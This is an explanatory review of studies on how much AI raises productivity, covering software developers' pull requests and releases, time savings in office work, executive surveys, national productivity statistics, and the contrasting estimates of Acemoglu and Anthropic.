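In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the number had doubled ten months after he set the goal.

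AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once in early 2026, so it could have come from better models, AI code review, or something unrelated. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

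There is little sign that programmers submitted more pull requests without doing more work, as people may when managers count them. Splitting up work should have made the median pull request smaller, but it grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks don't measure how much the added code was worth.

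The gains were very uneven. The heaviest quarter of users submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, while the lightest users gained nothing. However, developers may also use AI more when they have more work to do. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The weaker result in older repositories fits the slowdown METR found on large, mature projects.

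The extra code also had to go through review. The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a team undoes a change only if someone notices a problem with it. Code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years would not show up in this share, and fewer people now read the code closely enough to spot such problems.

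Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

The company was also close to a best case, with no limit on AI spending and plenty of new code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found a smaller gain among tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. Those who adopted agents such as Claude Code in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those tools.

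### From code to software that people use

Customers don't use pull requests, so *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work past that stage. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

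AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, later agents write code under the programmer's supervision, and the newest agents take a task and work on it alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. Lines of code rose 17-fold, so the amount of code is a poor measure of what a developer delivers. Kwa similarly argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is a poor measure of researchers' output, since coding is only part of their job.

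The gain in releases grew with newer tools, from 10% with autocomplete alone to 30% with all three, but the gap between the gains in code and releases also widened. With autocomplete, developers made 36% more commits, so the two gains were still fairly close.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people use the extra software, looking at the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, quickly at Apple and Chrome and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps found almost no audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones, and the data don't show which.

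There are other reasons to be careful with the 30%. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy stretch of work, and matching can only partly correct for that. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Some of the missing releases may just be late, because code can take weeks or months to ship and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026).

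Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, cover much of the work inside companies that GitHub's public data misses. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI at different times. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that teams marked as resolved, which happens once the code is in use. That number rose only slightly, the increase was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

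Chen and Stratton estimated how long each task should take an engineer and found no sign that teams were taking on bigger tasks, which would have meant more work for the same number of tasks. They found that reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The gains in code they measured are much smaller than Demirer's, partly because they average over whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools.

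### How large is each part of the gap?

The table runs from the time a developer spends on a task to the software that people use.

| What the study counts | Change with AI | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, early 2025 | 19% more | Becker and colleagues |
| Time per task, from August 2025 | 4% less (new recruits), 18% less (returning developers) | METR |
| Lines of code | 30% more | Chen and Stratton |
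| Lines of code | 17-fold | Demirer and colleagues |
| Pull requests | 23% more | Chen and Stratton |
| Pull requests | 24% more | Murphy-Hill and colleagues |
| Pull requests | 1.5- to 2.1-fold | He and colleagues |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold | Demirer and colleagues |
| Finished tasks | no clear rise, at most 12% more | Chen and Stratton |
| Releases | 30% more | Demirer and colleagues |
| Use of new apps | no rise | Demirer and colleagues |

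Time saved is the clearest measure of how AI helps one person with one task, while the use of new apps comes closest to measuring what the work is meant to achieve. Pull requests fall between the two, and many studies rely on them, probably because they are easy to count.

The best evidence of how much people misjudge their own speed comes from the 2025 trial, which measured felt and actual speed in the same developers. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people still overestimate by that much, the threefold speed-up in METR's survey was actually about twofold.

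The older tools used in the first trial account for a similar factor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in that trial, and 18% less time for the returning developers in the second. Relative to working without AI, developers were therefore about 1.5 times as fast with the newer tools as with the older ones. The true factor is probably higher because of the tasks that developers held back. Better tools explain much of the difference between the 2025 trial and what developers say today. They explain little of why finished software lags behind code, since that gap was widest with the newest tools.

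In Demirer's data, commits rose 2.8-fold and releases 1.3-fold, a difference of more than a factor of two. So when a developer reports working three times as fast and the company ships only slightly more, a rough guess is that a third of the gap comes from the developer misjudging their speed and two-thirds from work that is delayed or dropped after the code is written. This split could easily be off, because the two estimates behind it come from different groups of people and together would more than explain the gap between a threefold speed-up and 30% more releases. But even if developers judged their speed perfectly, much of the gain would be lost before it reached users.

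## How much time does AI save in other office work?

Programmers can hand much of their work to AI, but many office jobs mix writing, meetings, phone calls and decisions. Researchers who choose a suitable task and time people on it often find that AI saves a lot of time, but the savings usually come to a few percent when researchers ask people about their whole working week.

### Trials of chosen tasks

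In one of the first trials of ChatGPT, Noy and Zhang gave about 450 professionals writing tasks typical of marketing and human resources, and randomly chose half of them to use it (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). People took about 27 minutes per task without ChatGPT and 17 with it, a saving of 37%. The less skilled writers gained the most.

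In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents while a company gradually introduced an AI assistant, and compared agents who already had it with those still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, so each problem took about 13% less time. The gain was 34% for novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), while *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports no significant help for the most skilled or experienced agents.

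AI can also slow experts down. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised trial in customer service on Alibaba's shopping platform, where an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings overall. But agents handle several chats at once, and the top performers who used the assistant left each chat waiting longer and answered more slowly. Their customers were also more likely to get in touch again straight away.

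The benefit of AI also depends on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

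The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI, covered more varied work in a February 2026 pilot study, *AI and the future of work*. It recruited 500 people online and randomly gave some of them a leading model from early 2025. The four tasks were based on activities common to many occupations and required no specialist knowledge. On average, people with AI scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. These figures imply that they took about 22% less time, but times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

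The effects varied widely between tasks. AI improved the quality of monitoring by 22% and of technical drafting by 23%, without a clear effect on speed. It cut the time needed to explain information to others by 42% but did not clearly improve quality. It had no measurable effect on planning and prioritising, which called for open-ended proposals. These results are rough because the 500 people were spread over four tasks.

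Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 ads in total. People paired with an AI agent made 50% more ads each than people paired with another person, and the text of their ads was better. Because a pair with an AI agent had only one person, it made about three-quarters as many ads as a pair of people.

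### Whole jobs in Denmark

The most thorough evidence on whole jobs comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) covers 11 occupations in which chatbots can help with at least some tasks, including accountants, teachers, journalists, lawyers, office clerks and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

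Users said they saved an average of 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot. Across all their working hours, the average saving was 2.8%, or about an hour in a 37-hour Danish working week. It ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools didn't encourage chatbots to 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers did.

Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots had affected pay and hours by comparing users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Users already earned more before the launch, and by June 2024 the gap hadn't changed noticeably. They could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%.

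*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an update, extends the records to December 2024. It again finds no effect, although it rules out only effects larger than 2%. Pay did not change even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Nearly 98% of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

Chatbot users became more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but too few switched to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs, or people who had just started a new job may have found chatbots especially useful.

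Workers may produce more even if their pay and hours stay the same. Someone who saves an hour a week rarely leaves work an hour early, and the employer may not notice the extra work or pay for it. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains led to higher pay. They couldn't check output directly because their data on companies' finances ended in 2022.

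### What workers in the US and Britain report

Bick, Blandin and Deming regularly survey US workers, asking those who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. In late 2024, 23% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week. These users saved 5.4% of their work hours, according to *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). This is nearly twice the Danish figure, partly because the Danish average includes people who use chatbots only occasionally.

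*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that AI saved 1.4% of all US working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, including the hours of people who don't use it. In a 40-hour week, the saving rose from 34 minutes to 52. In business and finance occupations, the saving roughly doubled, from 1.5% in early 2025 to 3.2% a year later.

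The savings behind these averages vary widely between workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers last summer. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 9% said it saved them eight hours or more. Even if everyone in these groups saved only the minimum for their group, the average across all workers surveyed would be 58 minutes a week, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week.

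This is above the estimate by Bick and colleagues even though it is a minimum. One reason could be that the highest answer they offer is "more than 4" hours, which doesn't distinguish somebody who saves five hours from somebody who saves fifteen. Depending on how many hours they count that answer as, they may understate the largest savings. But few people can judge accurately how long their week would have taken without AI, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

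The Lazer survey found that 59% of workers with a graduate degree saved at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those whose education ended with high school. This is compatible with the trials in which less skilled people gained most, because those trials gave everyone the same tool and the same kind of task. In ordinary work, 74% of people with a graduate degree use AI at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. The jobs of people with a graduate degree may also involve more tasks that suit AI.

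British civil servants report savings similar to those of US users. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* describes a three-month trial of Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, in which more than 20,000 people saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that staff in a trial at the Department for Work and Pensions saved 19 minutes a day. These savings are about 6% and 4% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

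### From a task to a week

Suppose AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 30%, and those tasks fill a tenth of somebody's week. The total saving is

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 3% of the week

A worker whose four hours of suitable tasks take 2.8 hours with AI saves 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. A trial of those tasks would correctly find a 30% saving, and a survey about the whole job would correctly find 3%. Even if AI did the tasks instantly, the worker would save only 10% of the week.

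The Danish data show this dilution. The typical user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day. Users saved 6–7% of their hours on those days, which would be about 2% across all working days. The average was higher, at 2.8%, presumably because the most frequent users saved the most. By contrast, conversations with customers are most of the job for the customer support agents in Brynjolfsson's study.

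But AI also saved the Danish workers less time for each minute they used it. In Noy and Zhang's trial, people pasted in a large block of text, presumably written by ChatGPT, after about three minutes and spent another 14 minutes editing. They saved ten minutes from those three minutes of use. The Danish users spent 2.2% of their hours using chatbots and saved 2.8%, so each minute of use saved only about 1.3 minutes. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that chatbots were less suited to ordinary tasks than to the tasks in the trial.

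Researchers tend to run trials in jobs where they expect AI to help. Humlum and Vestergaard found the largest time savings in the occupations that earlier trials had covered, such as customer support, marketing and software. Teachers, accountants and financial advisers saved about half as much.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found an average time saving of 1.9% across 156 work tasks. The saving reached 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints.

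Many people also don't use AI for tasks it could help with. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. No more than 70% of the people who did any given task used AI for it, and for three out of five tasks the share was 20% or less. If AI saves 30% of the time on a task but only a fifth of the people who do that task use it, the average saving is 6%.

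Employers can influence how many workers use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 41% of Danish workers had used one at work when their employers took no steps to promote chatbots, compared with 93% when employers encouraged their use, paid for a company version and offered training. Most trials give everyone in the treatment group a working tool and a suitable task, so their results reflect conditions closer to this best case.

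### Checking, correcting and new work

Some of the time AI saves goes into work that AI creates. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) describes a trial of Copilot with 1,000 staff at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Most users saved time, particularly on writing, but other tasks took longer than before. An extract from the evaluation, *Major M365 pilot shows small modest AI improvements*, gives scheduling and making images as examples of slower tasks. People lost time mainly because Copilot's output wasn't good enough or because they took on tasks they wouldn't have done without it. These extra tasks resemble the "Cadillac tasks" that METR found among programmers.

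In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 42% of the tasks workers described involved producing content, such as drafts and ideas, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing rules for its use. They classed 35% as checks on quality, ethics or compliance. For example, many teachers now try to detect homework that pupils wrote with AI.

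Some of this extra work falls on people who don't use AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. Survey researchers miss this work if they only ask users how much longer their own tasks would have taken without AI.

Estimates of workers' own time savings can also miss savings for their company. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said AI now handled at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. A manager who has AI prepare slides instead of paying a designer may save none of their own time, but the company no longer needs the designer's hours.

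### Where the saved time goes

In Denmark, 85% of AI users said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or had more leisure. About 30% spent more time on the same task, which could improve the quality of the work. These answers make it unlikely that people simply waste the time, but they don't show how much the other tasks are worth.

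The Department for Business and Trade looked for evidence that Copilot raised productivity and found none. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. But colleagues would find it hard to notice a few minutes saved each day, so their observations are weak evidence against a small gain.

Some employers seem to be asking for more work. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Higher expectations could lead workers to use the time they save to get more done, though workplaces that adopt AI widely may be more demanding anyway.

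### How old are the tools?

Most of these results come from models that are now well out of date.

| Study | AI that people used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Assistant from the GPT-3 era, 2020–2022 | 15% more problems resolved per hour |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT, early 2023 | 37% less time per task |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | 25% faster on suitable tasks |
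| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbots available by late 2024 | 2.8% of users' hours saved |
| AI Security Institute | Leading model from early 2025 | 61% more points per minute |
| Bick and colleagues | Whatever workers used up to mid-2026 | 2.2% of all workers' hours saved |

AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises AI research, recommends citing the customer support study for its explanation rather than its numbers. The explanation, that AI passes on to newer staff what the best agents already know, could remain true with better models. The size of the gain will probably change, since a current model can handle many requests that the old assistant could not. The same applies to the consultants' trial. AI is still better at some tasks than others, but a problem that GPT-4 could not solve may be easy now.

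The Danish pay records are good evidence about the first two years of chatbots. But they end in December 2024, when few offices had agents that could carry out a long task by themselves, so they are weak evidence about pay today.

However, the use of older models can't explain the whole gap between the time AI saves on individual tasks and the time it saves across a job. The US surveys run to the middle of 2026, when much better models were available, and the average saving across all workers was still only a few percent. Some people may have been using older or free tools, but the benefit of a better model is also limited if it helps with only a few hours of work a week. For the worker with four hours of suitable tasks, doubling the saving on those tasks would free another 72 minutes a week. Saving 30% on half of the other 36 hours would free more than five hours.

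## Why do firms and economies show smaller gains than individual tasks?

Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saves 2.2% of working hours in the US as of mid-2026. At that rate, a company with 100 employees gains the time of about two more. Even if all of that time went into extra output, its managers might not notice, because sales per employee can easily move by more than 2% for other reasons. So an executive who sees no effect from AI could be right, or could be missing a gain of a percent or two.

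### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used some kind of AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. This includes older technologies such as robotics, and only 41% used language models to generate text. The US Census Bureau, which asks a different question in its survey, found that just 18% of American businesses used AI in December 2025.

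More than 90% of the executives said that AI had not changed the number of people they employed over the past three years. Eighty-nine percent reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as the volume of sales per employee. Yotzov and colleagues put the average productivity gain at 0.29% over the three years.

That average is rough because executives chose from five answers, and the team counted any gain below 5% as 2.5% and any larger gain as 7.5%. A company that gained 0.5% would probably have answered "no impact", while a 30% gain would have counted as 7.5%.

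The same executives expect more from the next three years. On average, they think AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. US executives expect the largest productivity gain, 2.3%. But 60% of firms still expect no effect on productivity, and the 12% that expect a gain of more than 5% account for about three-fifths of the total expected gain.

These forecasts deserve some weight because executives in the surveys predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. But they had years of experience with ordinary changes in sales, and they have little experience with AI. For their AI forecasts to be right, the gain would have to be about five times as large as the one they have seen so far.

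Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 US executives, mostly finance chiefs, how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to get an implied productivity gain. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and reduced its staff by 0.5%, for example, the implied gain would be 1.5%.

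| Productivity gain from AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived, firms with under 500 workers | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Perceived, larger firms | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Implied by revenue and employment, all firms | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The perceived gains for 2025 were about three times as large as the implied ones. Both figures rest on executives' judgements about what AI did, not on company accounts, so the smaller one isn't necessarily the true gain. Revenue can also be a misleading measure of productivity. If a firm uses AI to produce 3% more with the same staff but has to cut its prices by 3% to sell it all, its revenue hardly changes.

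Gains at individual firms can also overstate the gain to the whole economy. A firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor raises its own revenue per worker, but the country as a whole may produce no more than before. This matters because Baslandze and colleagues found the implied gains mostly at firms that used AI to improve products or reach customers, and found no clear gain at firms that were trying to reduce labour costs.

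The two surveys also gave different estimates, although the Atlanta Fed helped run both. US executives in the first reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, while the answers of those in the second implied 0.6% in 2025 alone. The questions and answer options differed, and with effects this small, such details can easily double the result.

### Why national statistics don't settle it

US output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The preliminary figure, in the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower because it predated the latest data on output and hours.

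Output per hour has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. AI can't be the whole reason for the pickup, because nearly three years of the current period came before ChatGPT.

AI's possible contribution is also small enough for errors in the data to obscure. If workers had turned every saved hour into output as valuable as the rest of their work, the growth in saved hours estimated by Bick and colleagues would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The latest data revision alone changed the estimate of annual productivity growth by 0.3 points.

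Quarterly figures are even less reliable. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked 4.9% annualised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI, though productivity was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then raised the quarterly figure to 5.2% after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. It must since have lowered that figure, because it describes the 4.9% growth in the third quarter of 2026 as the fastest since 2020.

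Even perfect data wouldn't separate the benefits of using AI from the effects of building it. Economists usually divide productivity growth as follows:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

Here α is capital's share of income, usually around 0.3. If companies install enough servers to raise capital per hour by 2%, output per hour should rise by about 0.6%, even if nobody uses labour and capital more efficiently.

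Building data centres can raise measured productivity before the servers are running. If construction adds 1% to a country's output and 0.3% to hours worked, output per hour rises by about 0.7%. The effect in the US is smaller than its spending on chips might suggest, because imported chips don't count as US output.

Baslandze and colleagues cite an estimate that AI investment contributed at least about as much to US economic growth in 2025 as information technology did during the dot-com boom. A few large technology companies make nearly all of this investment. Most other firms rent AI through subscriptions, so extra capital accounts for only about 15% of the productivity gain that executives expect from AI in 2026.

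Strong national growth could therefore mean that a few companies are building many data centres, while the businesses that use AI are gaining little. Weak growth elsewhere could also hide a real gain from AI.

### How Acemoglu gets to 0.66%

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu instead adds up the savings from individual tasks. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings in one activity affect the whole economy.

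In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of US tasks within a decade. Earlier studies suggested an average gain of about 14% on such tasks (14.4% before rounding). Multiplying the two gives the increase in total factor productivity over the whole ten years:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The table shows how the result changes with each input. The multiplication becomes less accurate as the savings grow, so the larger results are only rough estimates.

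| Share of tasks affected | 14.4% saving | 30% saving | 60% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 12% | 24% |

The share of tasks affected by AI could in principle rise 22-fold, but the saving on those tasks could rise only about sevenfold before they cost nothing. At Acemoglu's estimate of the share, productivity would rise by only 4.6% even if AI did all the affected tasks for free.

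Some evidence suggests that 4.6% is too low. By January 2026, Anthropic had found that in 49% of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. But a task counts if it appears often enough in Anthropic's data on Claude use. Most people in the occupation may still do it without AI, and those who use Claude may not save much.

### Anthropic's much higher estimate

In November 2025, Anthropic used similar arithmetic and reached a very different answer. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would take a professional without AI, and how long they had taken with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. If the whole US economy adopted current models within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by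 an extra 1.1%.

The second figure is about 16 times Acemoglu's, and a rough calculation shows why. Cutting a task's time by 80% makes it five times as fast. Anthropic averages the natural logarithms of these speed-ups, and the logarithm of five is 1.61. Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years multiplies the total by about 1.195, which has a logarithm of 0.178. That is about 11% of 1.61, so the estimate is equivalent to a fivefold speed-up on 11% of all paid work.

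Anthropic's estimate uses a share of work 2.4 times as large as Acemoglu's, and its larger saving on each task accounts for the remaining factor of about seven between the two estimates. The share has more room to grow, but the estimates differ mostly in how much they say AI helps with a task. If the saving were 37%, as in Noy and Zhang's writing trial, Anthropic's estimate of 1.8% a year would fall to about 0.5%.

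The 80% is also the least certain part of the calculation. The conversations don't show how long people spend checking and correcting Claude's work afterward, and people probably use Claude for the tasks it does best. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.44, close to the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This gives some support to the estimates of how long tasks take without AI, but it doesn't test the estimated savings.

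In January 2026, Anthropic revised its estimate to allow for Claude sometimes failing and for the essential tasks in a job that AI doesn't speed up, which become bottlenecks.

Suppose a teacher spends half the week planning lessons and half teaching them, and AI makes planning five times as fast. If every lesson needs the same amount of planning as before, a week's work now takes 60% of a week, so the teacher could do 67% more work. Anthropic's original method would give a gain of 124%, because it assumes that extra planning can partly make up for a shortage of teaching. For the new estimate, Anthropic chose a value between these two cases.

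| Extra labour productivity growth per year, in percentage points | Based on chats with Claude | Based on companies' automated use |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If workers could instead shift easily towards the tasks AI speeds up most, and Claude never failed, the gain would be 2.2 to 2.6 points a year. But the lower figures seem more realistic for most jobs, because one task often can't replace another. A school, for example, can't replace its lessons with more lesson plans.

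Other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast by Briggs and Kodnani that generative AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for a decade. They also cite Misch and colleagues, who applied Acemoglu's method to Europe and estimated a gain in total factor productivity of about 1.1% over five years.

These figures describe what could happen once firms use AI for the tasks in question. The main explanations for why the gains are so hard to find today are slow adoption, the time it takes to reorganise work, uncounted investment, uncounted output, and the possibility that the gains really are small.

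### Many firms use AI, but not much

Executives are well placed to use AI and to tell others to use it, yet those in Yotzov's survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and more than a quarter didn't use it at all. Companies aren't spending much on it either. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357. Spending about a dollar a day per employee is unlikely to transform a business.

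AI use is growing quickly, at least in the UK. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of British firms using some form of AI rose from 61% to 71%, and the average time their executives spent using it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

If slow adoption is the main reason for the small gains, productivity should rise steadily as people use AI more. The share of work hours saved in the US has been growing by about half a percentage point a year. Three more years at that rate would add about 1.6%, close to the 1.4% that executives expect across the four countries. Most of that gain would have to come from heavier use at firms that already have AI, since executives expect the share of firms using it to rise only from 69% to 75%.

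Slow adoption may explain why many firms have gained nothing from AI, but it doesn't explain why firms that spend heavily on it haven't gained much more than firms that spend less. Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains at firms that invested in AI than at firms that didn't, but among the firms that invested, spending more brought only a modest extra gain.

### Reorganising the work

A company can give all its employees a chatbot within a week, but changing who does what takes much longer. Anthropic points out that the largest gains from electricity and computers came from reorganising production around them rather than from speeding up old tasks.

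At the software companies Chen and Stratton studied, AI agents brought more code and slower reviews, but hardly any more finished work. A company could hire more reviewers, automate some of the checks or ask for less code. Until it makes a change like these, faster programming mainly adds to the code waiting for review.

On this view, gains should be very uneven over the next few years. A company would gain little until it had changed how it works, and then a lot. New companies, which have no old procedures to replace, should do especially well. The evidence on this is mixed. Among British firms, younger ones are more likely to use AI, but the largest productivity gains are expected at large, high-paying firms. Those firms may have more routine work for AI to do, or more money and staff to reorganise.

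### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also affects productivity statistics while it is happening. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology makes measured productivity look worse at first and better later. Companies put staff time into training, new procedures and experiments. These are investments, like a new machine, but the statistics mostly don't count them as output.

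The table shows an invented company with a fixed number of workers. The company moves some of them from production to redesigning the work, and those who stay in production gradually become more productive. The last column values a year of redesign work the same as a year of production work at the start.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Output per production worker | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including redesign |
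|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4% | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 2 | 4% | 102 | 97.9 | 101.9 |
| 3 | 2% | 105 | 102.9 | 104.9 |
| 4 | 0% | 108 | 108 | 108 |

Measured productivity falls by 4% in the first year, although workers produce as much value as before. It then rises by 12.5% between years 1 and 4, although the true increase is 8%. If the J-curve explains today's small gains, productivity should grow unusually fast over the next few years, and official figures will overstate that growth.

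Baslandze and colleagues suggest that this is part of the reason perceived gains exceed implied ones. A small amount of hidden investment would be enough to explain the gap, which in 2025 was between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Many employees could easily spend that long trying out AI tools and learning to use them.

They also note that the gains executives perceived in 2025 closely match the revenue-based gains they expected for 2026, suggesting that revenue may lag by about a year. But the 2026 figures are forecasts, and executives who believe AI is already helping will naturally expect revenue to catch up, whether or not it does. Results for 2027 will provide a proper test, because a one-year lag would mean a revenue-based gain of about 3% that year, matching the gain executives perceived for 2026.

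There is little sign of a dip so far. Most executives in Yotzov's survey reported no effect, and among the rest, more reported gains than losses. Any J-curve has therefore been shallow for the average firm, so a very steep recovery is also less likely.

### Output that nobody counts

Some benefits of AI may never appear in sales figures. A support agent who gives clearer answers improves the service, but the company may charge the same price for it. Baslandze and colleagues think unmeasured quality accounts for another part of the gap between perceived and implied gains. If they are right, waiting longer won't close the gap, because workers and customers will keep noticing improvements that revenue doesn't reflect.

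Official statistics may also miss improvements in AI itself. The method that statistical agencies apply to software shows a much smaller fall in AI prices than Zhu's quality-adjusted index does. An agency that underestimates the fall in prices also underestimates the growth in what people get for their money.

This error is still too small to hide a boom. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was equal to only about a third of 1% of the US economy. Even if the statistics missed a doubling in the amount of AI this money buys, they would understate economic growth by only about 0.3 percentage points. The true effect would be smaller, because some customers are abroad and many are businesses. When businesses use AI to make something else, the benefit should appear in their own output.

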